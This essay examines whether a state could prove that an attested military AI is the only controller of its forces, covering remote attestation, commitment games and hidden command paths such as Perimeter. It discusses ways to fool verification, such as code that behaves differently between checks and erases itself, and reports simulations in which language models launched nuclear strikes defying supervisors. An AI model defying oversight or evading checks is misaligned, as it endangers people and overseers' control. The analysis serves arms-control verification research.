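# Proving that an attested military AI is the only system controlling a state's forces

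## What would a state have to prove?

An attested military AI is an artificial intelligence system that commands a state's armed forces and whose code another state can check by remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of the software it is running. A state would use such a system to commit itself to how it will act in a crisis. If it leaves the decision to fire to a program and lets a rival examine that program, the rival has some grounds for predicting what the state will do. Those grounds are weaker if someone else can also give the order to fire. No state is publicly known to have tried to prove that nobody else can, so the evidence on whether such a proof could succeed comes from computer security, game theory, nuclear command and arms control. Applying that evidence to a whole military is mostly inference.

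The host state is the state that discloses its AI. The verifier is the party the host state has to convince, either the other state or an inspectorate acting for it. The disclosed system is the AI's code and weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves).

### Binding a state through its machines

The idea that a program can make a promise believable is older than modern AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) traces the use of autonomous agents as commitment devices to work by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004. Much of the appeal is that a program can act on complicated conditions that would be hard to cover in a written contract. But a program can also leave its owner unable to back out in a crisis, and the paper warns that such commitments can be used for extortion and brinkmanship.

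Programs are one of several commitment devices. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) also lists reputation, contracts, hardware and delegation to a trusted third party, and adds that an agent can sometimes commit itself without outside help, for instance by destroying some of its own options. A host state delegates to an AI that it built and still owns rather than to a third party, so hardware would have to provide the trust that normally comes from using a third party.

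Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed Law-Following AI, in which agents serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends this proposal to relations between states. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. In Maas and Olasunkanmi's version, the agent reasons in writing before it accepts a goal or takes an action. It looks for treaty provisions that the plan might breach and considers their plausible readings. If the text is unclear, it can consult other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body. It then refuses if the likelihood of a breach exceeds an accepted level of legal risk, which the treaty itself might define.

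Maas and Olasunkanmi argue for this by considering an agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to the law. Such an agent might break a treaty without orders whenever that seemed to benefit its government, and outsiders could not tell whether it had been ordered to. A government that meant to keep its word would then struggle to show that it did. Intrusive monitoring could help, but it exposes military secrets, and that has caused arms control agreements to fail before. They argue that the parties need fewer inspections if the agent itself refuses to break the treaty.

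The argument depends on which agents the treaty covers. If a treaty bound only the agents that a state deploys in certain domains, the paper notes, the state could evade the rules by routing prohibited actions through agents that a different government department runs. Covering all of a state's agents, or all agents operating from its territory, would narrow this gap. The paper's own analysis uses the narrow scope, which leaves the gap open.

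The same evasion works without any AI, since a government whose declared agents refuse an order can give it to an officer. Treaty-following design restrains a particular piece of software, so it restrains the state only if the state must act through that software. Maas and Olasunkanmi also raise a narrower problem. Even if the parties published the instructions their agents run on, each would still need to verify that the other's agents are deployed with those instructions and remain so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise lists how countries can show each other that their AI systems have given properties as an open technical problem. Attestation is usually proposed as a way to do part of this.

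### How attestation works

Attestation starts from a hash, a short string of fixed length that a computer derives from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A program's hash therefore identifies it. Engineers use the term "measurement" for the hash of the software that a machine has loaded.

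Suppose the host state has given the verifier the code and weights of the disclosed system. The verifier computes their hash for itself and keeps it as a reference value. The exchange then has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the machine a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The machine measures the software it has loaded.
3. The machine's hardware signs the measurement and the challenge together, with a secret key that ordinary software on the machine cannot read.
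4. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the challenge is the one it sent, and that the measurement equals the reference value.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, write the reply of a very simple device as

H = MAC_K(Chal || AR)

where AR is the content of the memory under examination, Chal is the challenge, the two bars mean that the device joins them end to end, and MAC_K is a keyed checksum that only a holder of the secret key K can compute. Larger machines use a digital signature, so that the verifier needs only a public key. The challenge is there to defeat recordings. As Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, explain, an attacker could otherwise obtain a valid reply while the device was still clean, alter the device, and play the old reply back whenever someone asked.

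A computer loads its software in stages, so the software has to be measured in stages too. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a program in read-only memory that measures the bootloader, which measures the core of the operating system, which can then measure an application. They also describe machines with many parts, in which a lead component gathers signed evidence from the others and forwards it. An AI able to command an army would probably need that arrangement, since large models run on many processors at once.

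The host state's own staff must not be able to alter the program once it has loaded. A trusted execution environment is designed to prevent this. It is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can attest to which program is running. Several chipmakers sell such environments, and consumers already rely on them. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that its customers' devices will send data for AI processing only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that when the company extended the service to Google's data centres, it rooted the attestation of the most sensitive components in at least two independent vendors, so that users don't have to trust a single chipmaker. A verifier that distrusted the host state's suppliers would want a similar arrangement.

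The weak point of attestation between states is that the host state owns the machine, keeps it on its own territory and can have a national laboratory work on it. If the state extracts the signing key, it can forge any reply. According to Banks and colleagues, attestation protocols generally assume that no attacker has physical access to the device, because defending against such an attacker is infeasible in most settings. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, which is why an organisation may trust a device on its own premises and distrust the same model elsewhere.

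According to recent assessments, the technique is close to adequate in theory, but the hardware is some way behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates matching weights and code inside a trusted execution environment as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but doubts that existing hardware is secure enough for use between states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes attestation on AI chips as needing research and development before governments could rely on it. As a partial remedy, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests hardware that at least shows signs of tampering, with random inspections to check for them.

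A measurement taken when a program loads covers its code but not what happens as the code runs. Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SoK*, describe attacks that change no instructions but exploit memory errors to run fragments of the program in an order its designers never intended. Researchers have built ways to attest to the path of execution too, but these require extra storage and slow the program.

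None of these problems looks hopeless. Suppose engineers solve them all, and the verifier can be sure that the disclosed code is running on the machine it challenged.

### Five claims and a thousand launchers

Take a host state that declares 1,000 missile launchers and one disclosed system, which runs on a machine in a command bunker. Its assurance to the verifier contains five separate claims:

1. The disclosed code runs on this machine.
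2. The machine's orders reach the weapons.
3. The weapons accept no other orders.
4. No armed forces lie outside the arrangement.
5. All this stays true after the check.

If the verifier sends its challenge and receives a genuine signature and a matching hash, it has good evidence that the disclosed code runs on the machine, but no evidence for anything else on the list. The signed reply depends only on the machine's software, its key and the challenge. It would be the same if the state rewired the launchers, added more or scrapped them, so the verifier cannot learn about the launchers by studying the reply more closely.

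The cable that leaves the bunker may end at a computer next door that imitates 1,000 launchers and returns plausible acknowledgements. The disclosed system would still issue orders and receive reports, and its records would look much like those of a system that commanded an army. Or the cable may reach 700 real launchers while the other 300 take orders only from a regional headquarters. The verifier could settle some of this by picking launchers at random and watching them respond to the disclosed system, which would show that its orders get through.

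Demonstrations are much weaker evidence that the weapons accept no other orders. Imagine that each launcher stores two keys for recognising a valid order, one belonging to the disclosed system and the other to the general staff. All 1,000 launchers would pass every demonstration, but they would also fire on a general's order. Attesting the machine in the bunker cannot show which orders the launchers accept. Birkholz and colleagues describe a computer security design for this situation, in which dangerous equipment, such as a power grid or a chemical plant, accepts commands only from requesters whose attestation it has checked. Because the equipment does the checking, its owner decides what it will accept.

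Apple's scheme also stops being a good model here. The customer's phone holds the data and withholds it from any server that fails the check, so the party relying on the attestation also controls what is at stake. A verifier can draw conclusions from the host state's attestation but has no control over its launchers, which will still accept whatever orders the state built them to accept.

The claim that no armed forces lie outside the arrangement fails if the host state owns 1,100 launchers but declared only 1,000. Arms control specialists distinguish a correct declaration, which is accurate about what it lists, from a complete one, which leaves nothing out. The declaration could be correct about the 1,000 launchers while another ministry keeps the other 100 hidden and under human command. This is the other-department loophole that Maas and Olasunkanmi pointed out, applied to weapons. The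 same loophole exists for forces other than launchers, such as bombers, submarines and units that attack computer networks, unless the commitment deliberately excludes them and the verifier accepts that.

A state would also have to account for what its devices run between checks. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon study devices that behave differently between checks than during them. Ordinary attestation reveals nothing about a device's software before a check or between two checks, so malicious code can run and then erase itself. It doesn't need to know the schedule, because the incoming challenge warns it. The researchers built a small hardware module that securely logs when the program memory last changed, so the verifier learns how long the software has been in its reported state. The module is for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, which are far simpler than a machine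 that runs a large AI, and it covers only the time before a check. Birkholz and colleagues concede that a device's state might always change immediately after it has produced its evidence.

The host state's staff could pass a check at nine o'clock and replace the disclosed system five minutes later. More frequent checks would leave less time for a swap, but they cover only the machine in the bunker. They would not detect a second key that a technician adds to the launchers next year, or account for launchers that a factory has yet to build. The commitment also matters most at the outbreak of a war, when the host state has the strongest reason to abandon it and foreign inspectors have probably gone home.

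### Exclusivity as sole release authority

The claim that "the weapons accept no other orders" cannot be literally true of any modern force. Every guided missile and drone has an autopilot that moves its fins or rotors many times a second without orders from headquarters, and ground crews load software, run tests and switch equipment off. If all of this counted as control, a host state would have thousands of controllers and could never prove that the AI was the only one.

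Some products already on sale divide the work between two programs, one that decides what a drone is to do and one on board that flies it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) mentions command applications from defence contractors that assign tasks to drones automatically.

A rival cares about who can start an attack. Release authority is the power to order that a weapon be used, as distinct from steering or maintaining it, and a controller is any person, program or device whose orders the weapons will carry out. Exclusivity means that only the disclosed system holds release authority over the forces covered. In symbols, let F be the set of weapons covered, D the disclosed system, and R(w) the set of controllers whose release orders weapon w would carry out in at least one circumstance. D's orders reach the weapons if D belongs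 to R(w) for every w in F. Exclusivity is stricter and requires that R(w) = {D} for every w in F. Whether F includes all the state's forces is a separate question, called completeness.

Without the words "in some circumstance or other", a state could satisfy the definition while keeping a backup controller in reserve. A headquarters that takes over only when the disclosed system falls silent, for example, may never issue an order in peacetime, but it belongs in R(w) because the host state could silence the system by disconnecting it.

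Some people close to the weapons are not in R(w). A crew that can refuse to launch but cannot launch on its own has no release authority. A minister who gives the disclosed system its objectives also has none, provided the system really can refuse those objectives, because the minister then acts through the disclosed code and under its limits. If the code obeys the minister in everything, exclusivity may hold but be worth very little.

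Loitering munitions are hard to fit into this definition. They circle over an area and attack whatever their onboard software classifies as a target. If the disclosed system orders their use, it keeps release authority on a literal reading, but a different program selects the target. Broader orders leave more of the decision to that program. A verifier would have to insist either that orders specify their targets or that the host state also disclose and attest the onboard software.

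### Is arms control ready for this?

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that arms control diplomacy and technical verification "is not prepared for this new class of problems". They credit arms control with having reduced catastrophic risks in the past, and they attribute its success at verification to physical measurement. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured the neutrons coming from warheads to tell the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the outwardly identical SS-25, which it allowed. Trained experts on either side could check such a reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable test for AI that would reveal a harmful decision before the system makes it, and they judge that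 methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet mature enough to give evidence that experts would generally accept.

They support this with simulations. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five language models playing national decision-makers all escalated to some degree, with rare and hard-to-predict turns to violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found catastrophic behaviour in twelve newer models, including nuclear strikes launched in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Both studies were role-playing exercises with models that developers have since replaced, so they establish little about what a purpose-built command system would do. But the argument does not depend on how such a system would actually behave. If no method exists for verifying that a model will not escalate, two governments that command their forces through such models cannot verify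 each other's restraint.

Fujimoto and Benz's objection concerns what a known model will do, whereas exclusivity concerns whether that model is the one in charge. A verifier has to answer both questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other. Their contrast between measuring objects and judging software gives exclusivity a slight advantage, since launchers, cables and key stores are objects that an inspector can visit. The advantage is only slight because a key is a number, which somebody can copy without leaving a trace.

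The comparison with biological weapons is less encouraging. Decades of negotiation have failed to give the Biological Weapons Convention a formal verification regime. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the mix of governments and private firms involved, the worldwide spread of research capability, and the fact that most of the research has both peaceful and hostile uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly.

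Fujimoto and Benz also question whether a verifier should want exclusivity. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly declared a false alarm instead of following procedure. With cases like his in mind, they suggest that the best arms control might be for each nation to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their military systems. A verifier that took this advice would ask the host state to preserve human authority over its launchers. If that authority included the power to order a launch, the host state would give up exclusivity at the verifier's request.

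## How much is a commitment worth if a second controller may exist?

Two states that distrust each other face a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose each state either arms or holds back, and a state that has armed attacks one that has held back. Using numbers invented for illustration, each state gains 3 if both hold back and gets 0 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 5 and its victim loses 10.

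If its rival holds back, a state gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If its rival arms, it gets 0 by arming and loses 10 by holding back. So if the two states choose once, without knowing each other's choice, both arm and each gets 0.

### Programs that read each other

Disclosed programs offer a way out. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines players who hand a computer a program instead of choosing a move. He relies on an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose that both states submit this program:

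*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, arm.*

The files match, so both states hold back and each gains 3. If one state submits a program that arms, the files no longer match, so the rival's program arms too and the first state gets 0. No other program would earn it more than 3, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. When the choices are programs, Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

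He also proves, more generally, that programs can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives every player at least its threat point, which is the payoff a player can still secure when all the others try to hold its payoff down. If all the files match, each program plays its part in the agreed outcome. If one player's file differs, the other programs switch to the moves that hold that player to its threat point.

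Exact matching is fragile, since an extra space in one file would trigger the punishment. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses provability logic, the mathematics of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, to get programs with different code to cooperate. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes another, more robust program. Programs can also predict each other by simulation, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation-based programs cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's general theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

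The players may not need to see each other's whole program. In *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (2014), each of two players learns only which broad class the other's rule belongs to. They can still come arbitrarily close to any payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. A host state might therefore be able to keep some of its code secret without losing the benefit of disclosure.

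All this work requires players to know less about each other's programs, but it still assumes that the submitted program determines the player's move. Tennenholtz explicitly assumes that the chosen moves are carried out, and says the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries them out. In a military, that authority is whoever controls the launchers.

Suppose the host state submits the matching program but keeps a general who can launch without it. The files match, the verifier's program holds back, and the general attacks, so the host state gets 5 instead of 3. A verifier that foresees this will arm, whatever the host state's program contains. If keeping such a general doesn't lower the host state's payoff and the verifier can't detect it, disclosure achieves nothing and both states get 0 again.

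### Commitments that the other side sees imperfectly

A real verifier would probably have some inconclusive evidence about second controllers. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which one player commits first and the other sees the commitment imperfectly. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a useful commitment must be irreversible and that the rival must learn of it reliably. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, examined the second condition and concluded that "even a slight amount of noise" in what the rival observes eliminates the advantage of moving first.

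Huck and Müller built a laboratory game close to an example of Bagwell's. A leader chooses S or C. The follower receives a signal of that choice and then makes her own. The payoffs, in German marks, are as follows, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always wants to match the leader. The leader earns 4.80 if both play S and 3.20 if both play C. But if the follower's move is fixed, whichever it is, the leader earns 1.60 more by playing C than by playing S. When the follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, the leader commits to S, the follower matches it, and the leader earns 4.80.

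Now suppose the signal is wrong one time in a hundred and the follower is certain that the leader will play S. She would take a C signal for an error and play S anyway. The leader could therefore switch to C and earn 6.40, so her certainty was misplaced. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where nobody randomises, has both players choosing C, just as if the follower had seen no signal. A verifier that trusted a host state completely would have the same problem, because it would dismiss any sign of a second controller as an error.

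Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players randomise with set probabilities. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. In Huck and Müller's version, with an error rate of ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower always plays S after an S signal, and plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a C signal. The leader cheats, by playing C, just often enough that a C signal is equally likely to mean cheating or error, which gives the follower a reason to take it seriously.

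By these formulas, the leader earns about 4.78 marks on average when 1% of signals are wrong and 4.60 when 10% are wrong. In both cases, the leader keeps most of the 1.60 marks that commitment adds under perfect observation. The equilibrium no longer exists once more than a quarter of signals are wrong.

Huck and Müller's experiments mostly support van Damme and Hurkens. Economics students played for five rounds, with a new partner each time. At 1% noise, 19 of the 20 leaders chose S in the last round. At 10% noise, only 7 of 20 chose S in the first round, but 14 did in the fifth. In a separate ten-round session at the same noise level, 9 of 11 chose it in each of the last three rounds. Followers generally believed the signal, and leaders learned to rely on that. States deciding whether to disarm would have no practice rounds, so the first-round behaviour at 10% noise, which was closer to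 Bagwell's prediction, may be the better guide.

Theory has not settled the matter either. Schlag (2001) tested the noisy game under a wide range of evolutionary and learning processes and found that almost all of them still allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) is more encouraging about games with many players. It shows that, unless the payoffs line up in a special way, at least one outcome from the game without noise approximately survives when the noise is small.

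The cost of observing a commitment can reduce its value as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action, the payoffs are the same as if she could not observe it at all. A verifier that was sure of the host state's honesty would see no point in paying for inspectors, and a host state that expected no inspectors would have less reason to be honest. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. States might also avoid the problem with a treaty that obliges the verifier to inspect even when it believes the host state is honest.

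In Bagwell's game, observation errors are random, but a host state can partly control what the verifier sees. Van Damme and Hurkens's argument applies only if the signal is usually right, and attestation gives no signal about a hidden general.

Evidence that cannot be a false alarm could be better than the kind Bagwell considers. Bagwell's argument depends on the verifier dismissing evidence of cheating when it expects honesty, but if inspectors found that a launcher accepts the general's orders, the verifier would believe them whatever it had expected. In Huck and Müller's game, a leader who could never be wrongly accused would keep to S as long as checks missed no more than half of all cheating. If they missed exactly half, cheating would earn an average of 4.80 (6.40 if undetected and 3.20 if detected), the same as honesty. Real inspections could still raise false alarms, for instance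 by mistaking a maintenance link for a launch circuit.

### Secret instructions to a delegate

A host state that puts an AI in charge of its forces is delegating, and economists have also studied delegation as a way to make commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* explains that a player commits to strategy X by handing the game to an agent with an irreversible instruction to play X. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether this still works if outsiders cannot see the agent's contract.

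*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) summarises Katz's result for contracts that nobody else can see: under certain conditions, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with delegation as without it. The player who hires the agent can write whatever contract suits its own interests, and its rivals expect it to do so. Katz's conditions are that everyone knows some contract would get the agent to do what its employer wants, and that agent and employer have the same preferences over income and effort. Software has no obvious counterpart to preferences over income, but a state that can build an obedient machine or choose loyal officers seems close to the situation Katz describes.

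Koçkesen and Ok show how delegation can sometimes work even when the contract is secret. In their example, one player proposes a split of 6 dollars, keeping either 5 or 1 and offering the rest to a second player. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Playing for herself, she would accept 1 dollar, so the first player makes the low offer. The second player could instead hire an agent under a "tough" contract, which rewards the agent for rejecting a low offer and accepting a high one. Under a "weak" contract, the agent earns its fee by accepting either offer.

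If the first player can see only that the second player has hired an agent, he has to guess which contract she signed. A high offer earns him 1 dollar for certain. A low offer earns him 5 dollars if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. He should make the high offer only if he thinks the contract is tough with probability at least 4/5. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he should assume it is tough, since paying an agent to accept a low offer would waste her money.

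The same reasoning does not make a host state's heavy spending on disclosure and attestation good evidence of its sincerity. In the bargaining game, the weak contract never repays its cost, whereas a host state that deceives its rival gets 5 instead of 3, which could repay the expense. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the employer and the agent cannot renegotiate once the game has started. A hidden override lets the host state do this by changing who is in charge after the verifier has committed itself.

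This case is close to Katz's, but his outsiders see no contract at all, whereas the verifier can read the disclosed system's code and perhaps confirm that it is running. The verifier cannot see whether some other arrangement overrides that code. If an override takes no effort and cannot be detected, the disclosed code is only the public part of a secret contract, and Katz's negative result should apply. A real override would be harder to hide than a secret contract, because launchers would have to accept its orders and people would have to know how to use it. The host state therefore has some chance of proving that it has no override.

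### How sure does the verifier have to be?

Return to the two states that can hold back or arm. Let q be the probability, in the verifier's judgement, that the disclosed system really governs the host state's forces. If it does, the verifier gains 3 by holding back. If a hidden controller is in charge and attacks, the verifier loses 10. Arming gives it 0 in both cases. Holding back is therefore at least as good as arming if

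3q − 10(1 − q) ≥ 0,

which means that q must be at least 10/13, or about 0.77. In general, for a gain G and a loss L, q must be at least L/(G + L). The threshold rises quickly as the possible loss grows:

| Loss if a hidden controller attacks | Lowest q at which holding back pays | Greatest tolerable doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 30 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.3% |

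Better attestation cannot make up for weak evidence of exclusivity. Suppose the verifier is 99% sure that the disclosed code is running on the machine in the bunker and, if it is, 60% sure that the launchers accept commands from nothing else. Then q, the probability that both are true, is about 0.59, well below the table's lowest threshold of 0.77. Perfect attestation would raise it only to 0.60. To reach the threshold, the verifier needs evidence about the launchers. Inspection could provide it only by finding things that a cheating state would struggle to hide or fake.

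The loss in the formula is the extra harm the verifier suffers from having held back. Suppose a hidden attack would do it 100 units of harm if it had held back and 90 if it had armed. The loss is then 10, so the threshold is again 0.77 rather than 0.97. A state whose own forces could survive a first strike might therefore accept more doubt than the size of modern arsenals would suggest. An expensive arms race also lowers the threshold. If arming costs the verifier 4 units regardless of who controls the host state's forces, holding back is the better choice once q exceeds 6/13, or about 0.46.

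The calculation also assumes that every hidden controller would attack. If the chance of an attack were only one in five, the verifier could hold back at any value of q when the loss is 10, and at a q of about 0.85 or higher when the loss is 100. Relying on that lower chance is risky, though, because a host state would probably save a hidden controller for the moment when its rival was most exposed, and the verifier might create that moment by holding back.

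### Promises and threats

So far the host state has been promising restraint. It might instead want its AI to threaten retaliation, for example if a rival seizes a border province. A second controller affects threats differently from promises of restraint.

A hidden power to attack ruins a promise of restraint, as in the case of the general who could launch without the program. But a hidden power only to stop the disclosed system, such as officers' secret ability to block its orders, makes an attack less likely and so does not undermine the promise, provided that stopping the system does not give another controller control of the launchers.

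A hidden power to stop the machine makes a threat less believable. Once the rival has taken the province, retaliation may badly harm the host state and win nothing back. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling notes that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came to act. A machine that nobody can halt would deal with that problem. If the host state's leaders can secretly halt it, the rival has to judge whether they would, and the threat is no more believable than one they made without the machine.

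Schelling's work also explains why a hidden power to attack can spoil a threat. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* he argues that a threat needs an assurance, which may be implicit, that the harm will not follow if the victim complies. Suppose the rival would gain 5 by taking the province and lose 15 if the host state struck it. Let p be the probability of a strike if the rival takes the province, and h the probability if it does not. The rival expects 5 − 15p from taking the province and −15h from leaving it alone, so the threat deters it if p − h is at least 1/3.

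If the rival expects no strike as long as it complies, a one-in-three chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. If there is a 30% chance that a hidden general will strike anyway, the chance of retaliation must be at least 63%, because complying now protects the rival less.

Larger weapons make a promise of restraint require more confidence and a threat of retaliation require less. When the loss from a hidden attack rises from 10 to 100, the promise needs a q of 0.97 instead of 0.77. When the harm from retaliation rises from 15 to 105, the threat needs a probability of only about 0.05 to work, as long as the rival is safe when it complies. A nuclear-armed state may therefore be able to deter a rival that has serious doubts about the state's machine, but it would need to remove nearly all doubt to reassure one.

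Past promises also provide better evidence than past threats. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a summary of an earlier book by Schelling, notes that a successful threat is never carried out, whereas a successful promise has to be. A run of kept promises therefore gives a rival some reason to trust the next one, but a run of successful threats doesn't show whether the threatener would act. The rival would learn little about a secret power to stop retaliation until it was too late to matter. A record of restraint is somewhat more informative, but a state saving its hidden controller for a crisis would have the same record in peacetime.

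The host state therefore has to prove different things depending on what it wants to commit itself to:

| Commitment | Effect of a hidden power to attack | Effect of a hidden power to stop | What the host state must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to attack | Ruins it | None | Nobody else can order an attack |
| Threat to retaliate | Weakens the assurance behind it | Ruins it, unless the rival expects the leaders to retaliate anyway | Nobody can halt retaliation, and nobody else can order an attack |
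| Promise to defend an ally | Little effect | Ruins it, unless the ally trusts the leaders to act anyway | Nobody can halt the defence |

A promise of restraint requires exclusivity in the sense of sole release authority, meaning that only the disclosed system can order a launch. This is not enough for a threat, because a technician could still cut the system's cable. Tennenholtz's general theorem needs proof both of sole release authority and that nobody can stop the system, since its programs cooperate with programs that match them, which is a promise, and punish those that do not, which is a threat. The punishment can also hurt the punisher, which would give leaders a reason to stop it if they secretly could.

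A state that only wants to reassure its rival can let officers refuse a launch, as long as they cannot order one. But if it wants its machine to make a more credible threat than its leaders could, those officers are a problem, because they might disobey just when the rival is deciding whether to believe the threat.

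## By what other routes can forces receive orders?

An order to fire reaches a weapon along a command path, the chain of people, links, keys and devices between a decision and a launch. A person or machine makes the decision, a code marks the order as genuine, a radio or cable carries it, and a crew or device at the launcher accepts it. A second controller needs all of these but can share most of them with the first. For example, a general who has a copy of the disclosed system's key and access to its transmitter doesn't need his own network.

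The best evidence on how many such paths a military keeps comes from nuclear command, where archives and retired officers have revealed arrangements that governments once hid. That evidence probably understates the problem for other forces, because most conventional weapons need no code and a crew can fire them on the orders of any officer it obeys.

### A second AI

A state could cheat most directly by running a second AI that it has not disclosed. This AI would need a computer, a trained model, reports from the field, and a way to send orders that the launchers accept. The computer and the model would be the easiest to obtain. Training a large model takes a data centre, but running one takes far less hardware, and the state could copy the disclosed system and alter the copy.

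A state could also start from a model that somebody else has published. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russian developers adapt freely available models, including Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA, for military use and run them on tightly controlled local systems. These tools address particular battlefield problems, and it doesn't follow that such a model could command an army, but a state evidently doesn't have to build a model from scratch to have a military AI.

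A second AI would leave traces in hardware, electricity use and staff, but so does any military data centre. Its connections would be more distinctive, because to command the forces it would need much the same stream of reports as the disclosed system receives. It would also need a key that makes the launchers accept its orders, either its own or a copy of the disclosed system's.

### Human commanders and old equipment

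A military that installs an AI commander already has human commanders, with radios, codes and crews trained to obey them. The host state therefore has to remove those commanders' ability to control its forces before its AI can be the only controller.

Official procedures are a poor guide to how much human control a state would have to remove to make an attested AI the only system controlling its forces. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, describes the "nuclear briefcases" held by Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff. The briefcases are terminals of a command system called Kazbek, and they transmit a code that permits the use of nuclear weapons. Permission requires a code from at least two of the three. Yet Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that the Russian and American militaries had custody of all the codes needed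 for an all-out attack, despite a widespread belief that they had to get essential codes from their presidents first. Both accounts can be true, because Ryabikhin describes the procedure and Blair was concerned with what the generals could physically do, which is what exclusivity depends on.

Human command leaves many traces because it takes many people. The central command post of Russia's missile forces has four rotating shifts and communicates with combat posts where, according to Ryabikhin, almost 6,000 officers are on duty. A military also has to rehearse any command path it relies on. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines an American instruction under which nuclear command is tested and the reliability of its procedures is given a numerical score. Officers who kept a path only in reserve could rehearse it less and leave fewer records, but they would probably be slower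 and make more mistakes when they used it.

A state might also keep a second path for orders without intending to cheat. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components in the American system. Separate military services and programmes added them over decades, and the equipment was last significantly upgraded in the 1980s. A host state would probably install its AI alongside equipment like this and keep the old system running until the new one had proved reliable.

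An old command system needs operators, spare parts and a receiver on the weapon that still accepts its codes. Its traces include antennas, maintenance contracts and the receivers themselves. If many offices own different parts of it, the host state may not be sure which links still work.

### Controllers that wait for silence

A fallback controller takes over when the main one is silent, destroyed or switched off. The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers call the Dead Hand. Ryabikhin describes it as a duplicate of the normal command system. It was meant to guarantee a launch from silos and submarines even if an enemy had destroyed Kazbek and the command systems of the individual services.

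Blair, a nuclear analyst at the Brookings Institution, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter. According to his account, it works as follows:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station a message that contains part of the codes for unlocking the missiles. This activates the station.
2. Devices at the station check whether communications with the general staff have broken down and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
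3. If both have happened, the station forms a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.
4. Communications rockets at those sites launch automatically. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
5. The missiles fire without any action by their local crews.

Accounts of Perimeter differ on how much people have to do. Blair says that a small team at the station carries out some mechanical procedures and the rest is automatic. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview published by KPBS (2009), says that Perimeter lets a junior official in a bunker launch. Ryabikhin warns that official sources have disclosed almost nothing about how it works, and he mentions unconfirmed reports that its central component uses AI software. The accounts therefore differ on who or what the second controller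 is, but they all describe one. An inspector who studied only the briefcases would have found a rule requiring two senior officials, but would have missed a system built to work after all three briefcase holders were dead.

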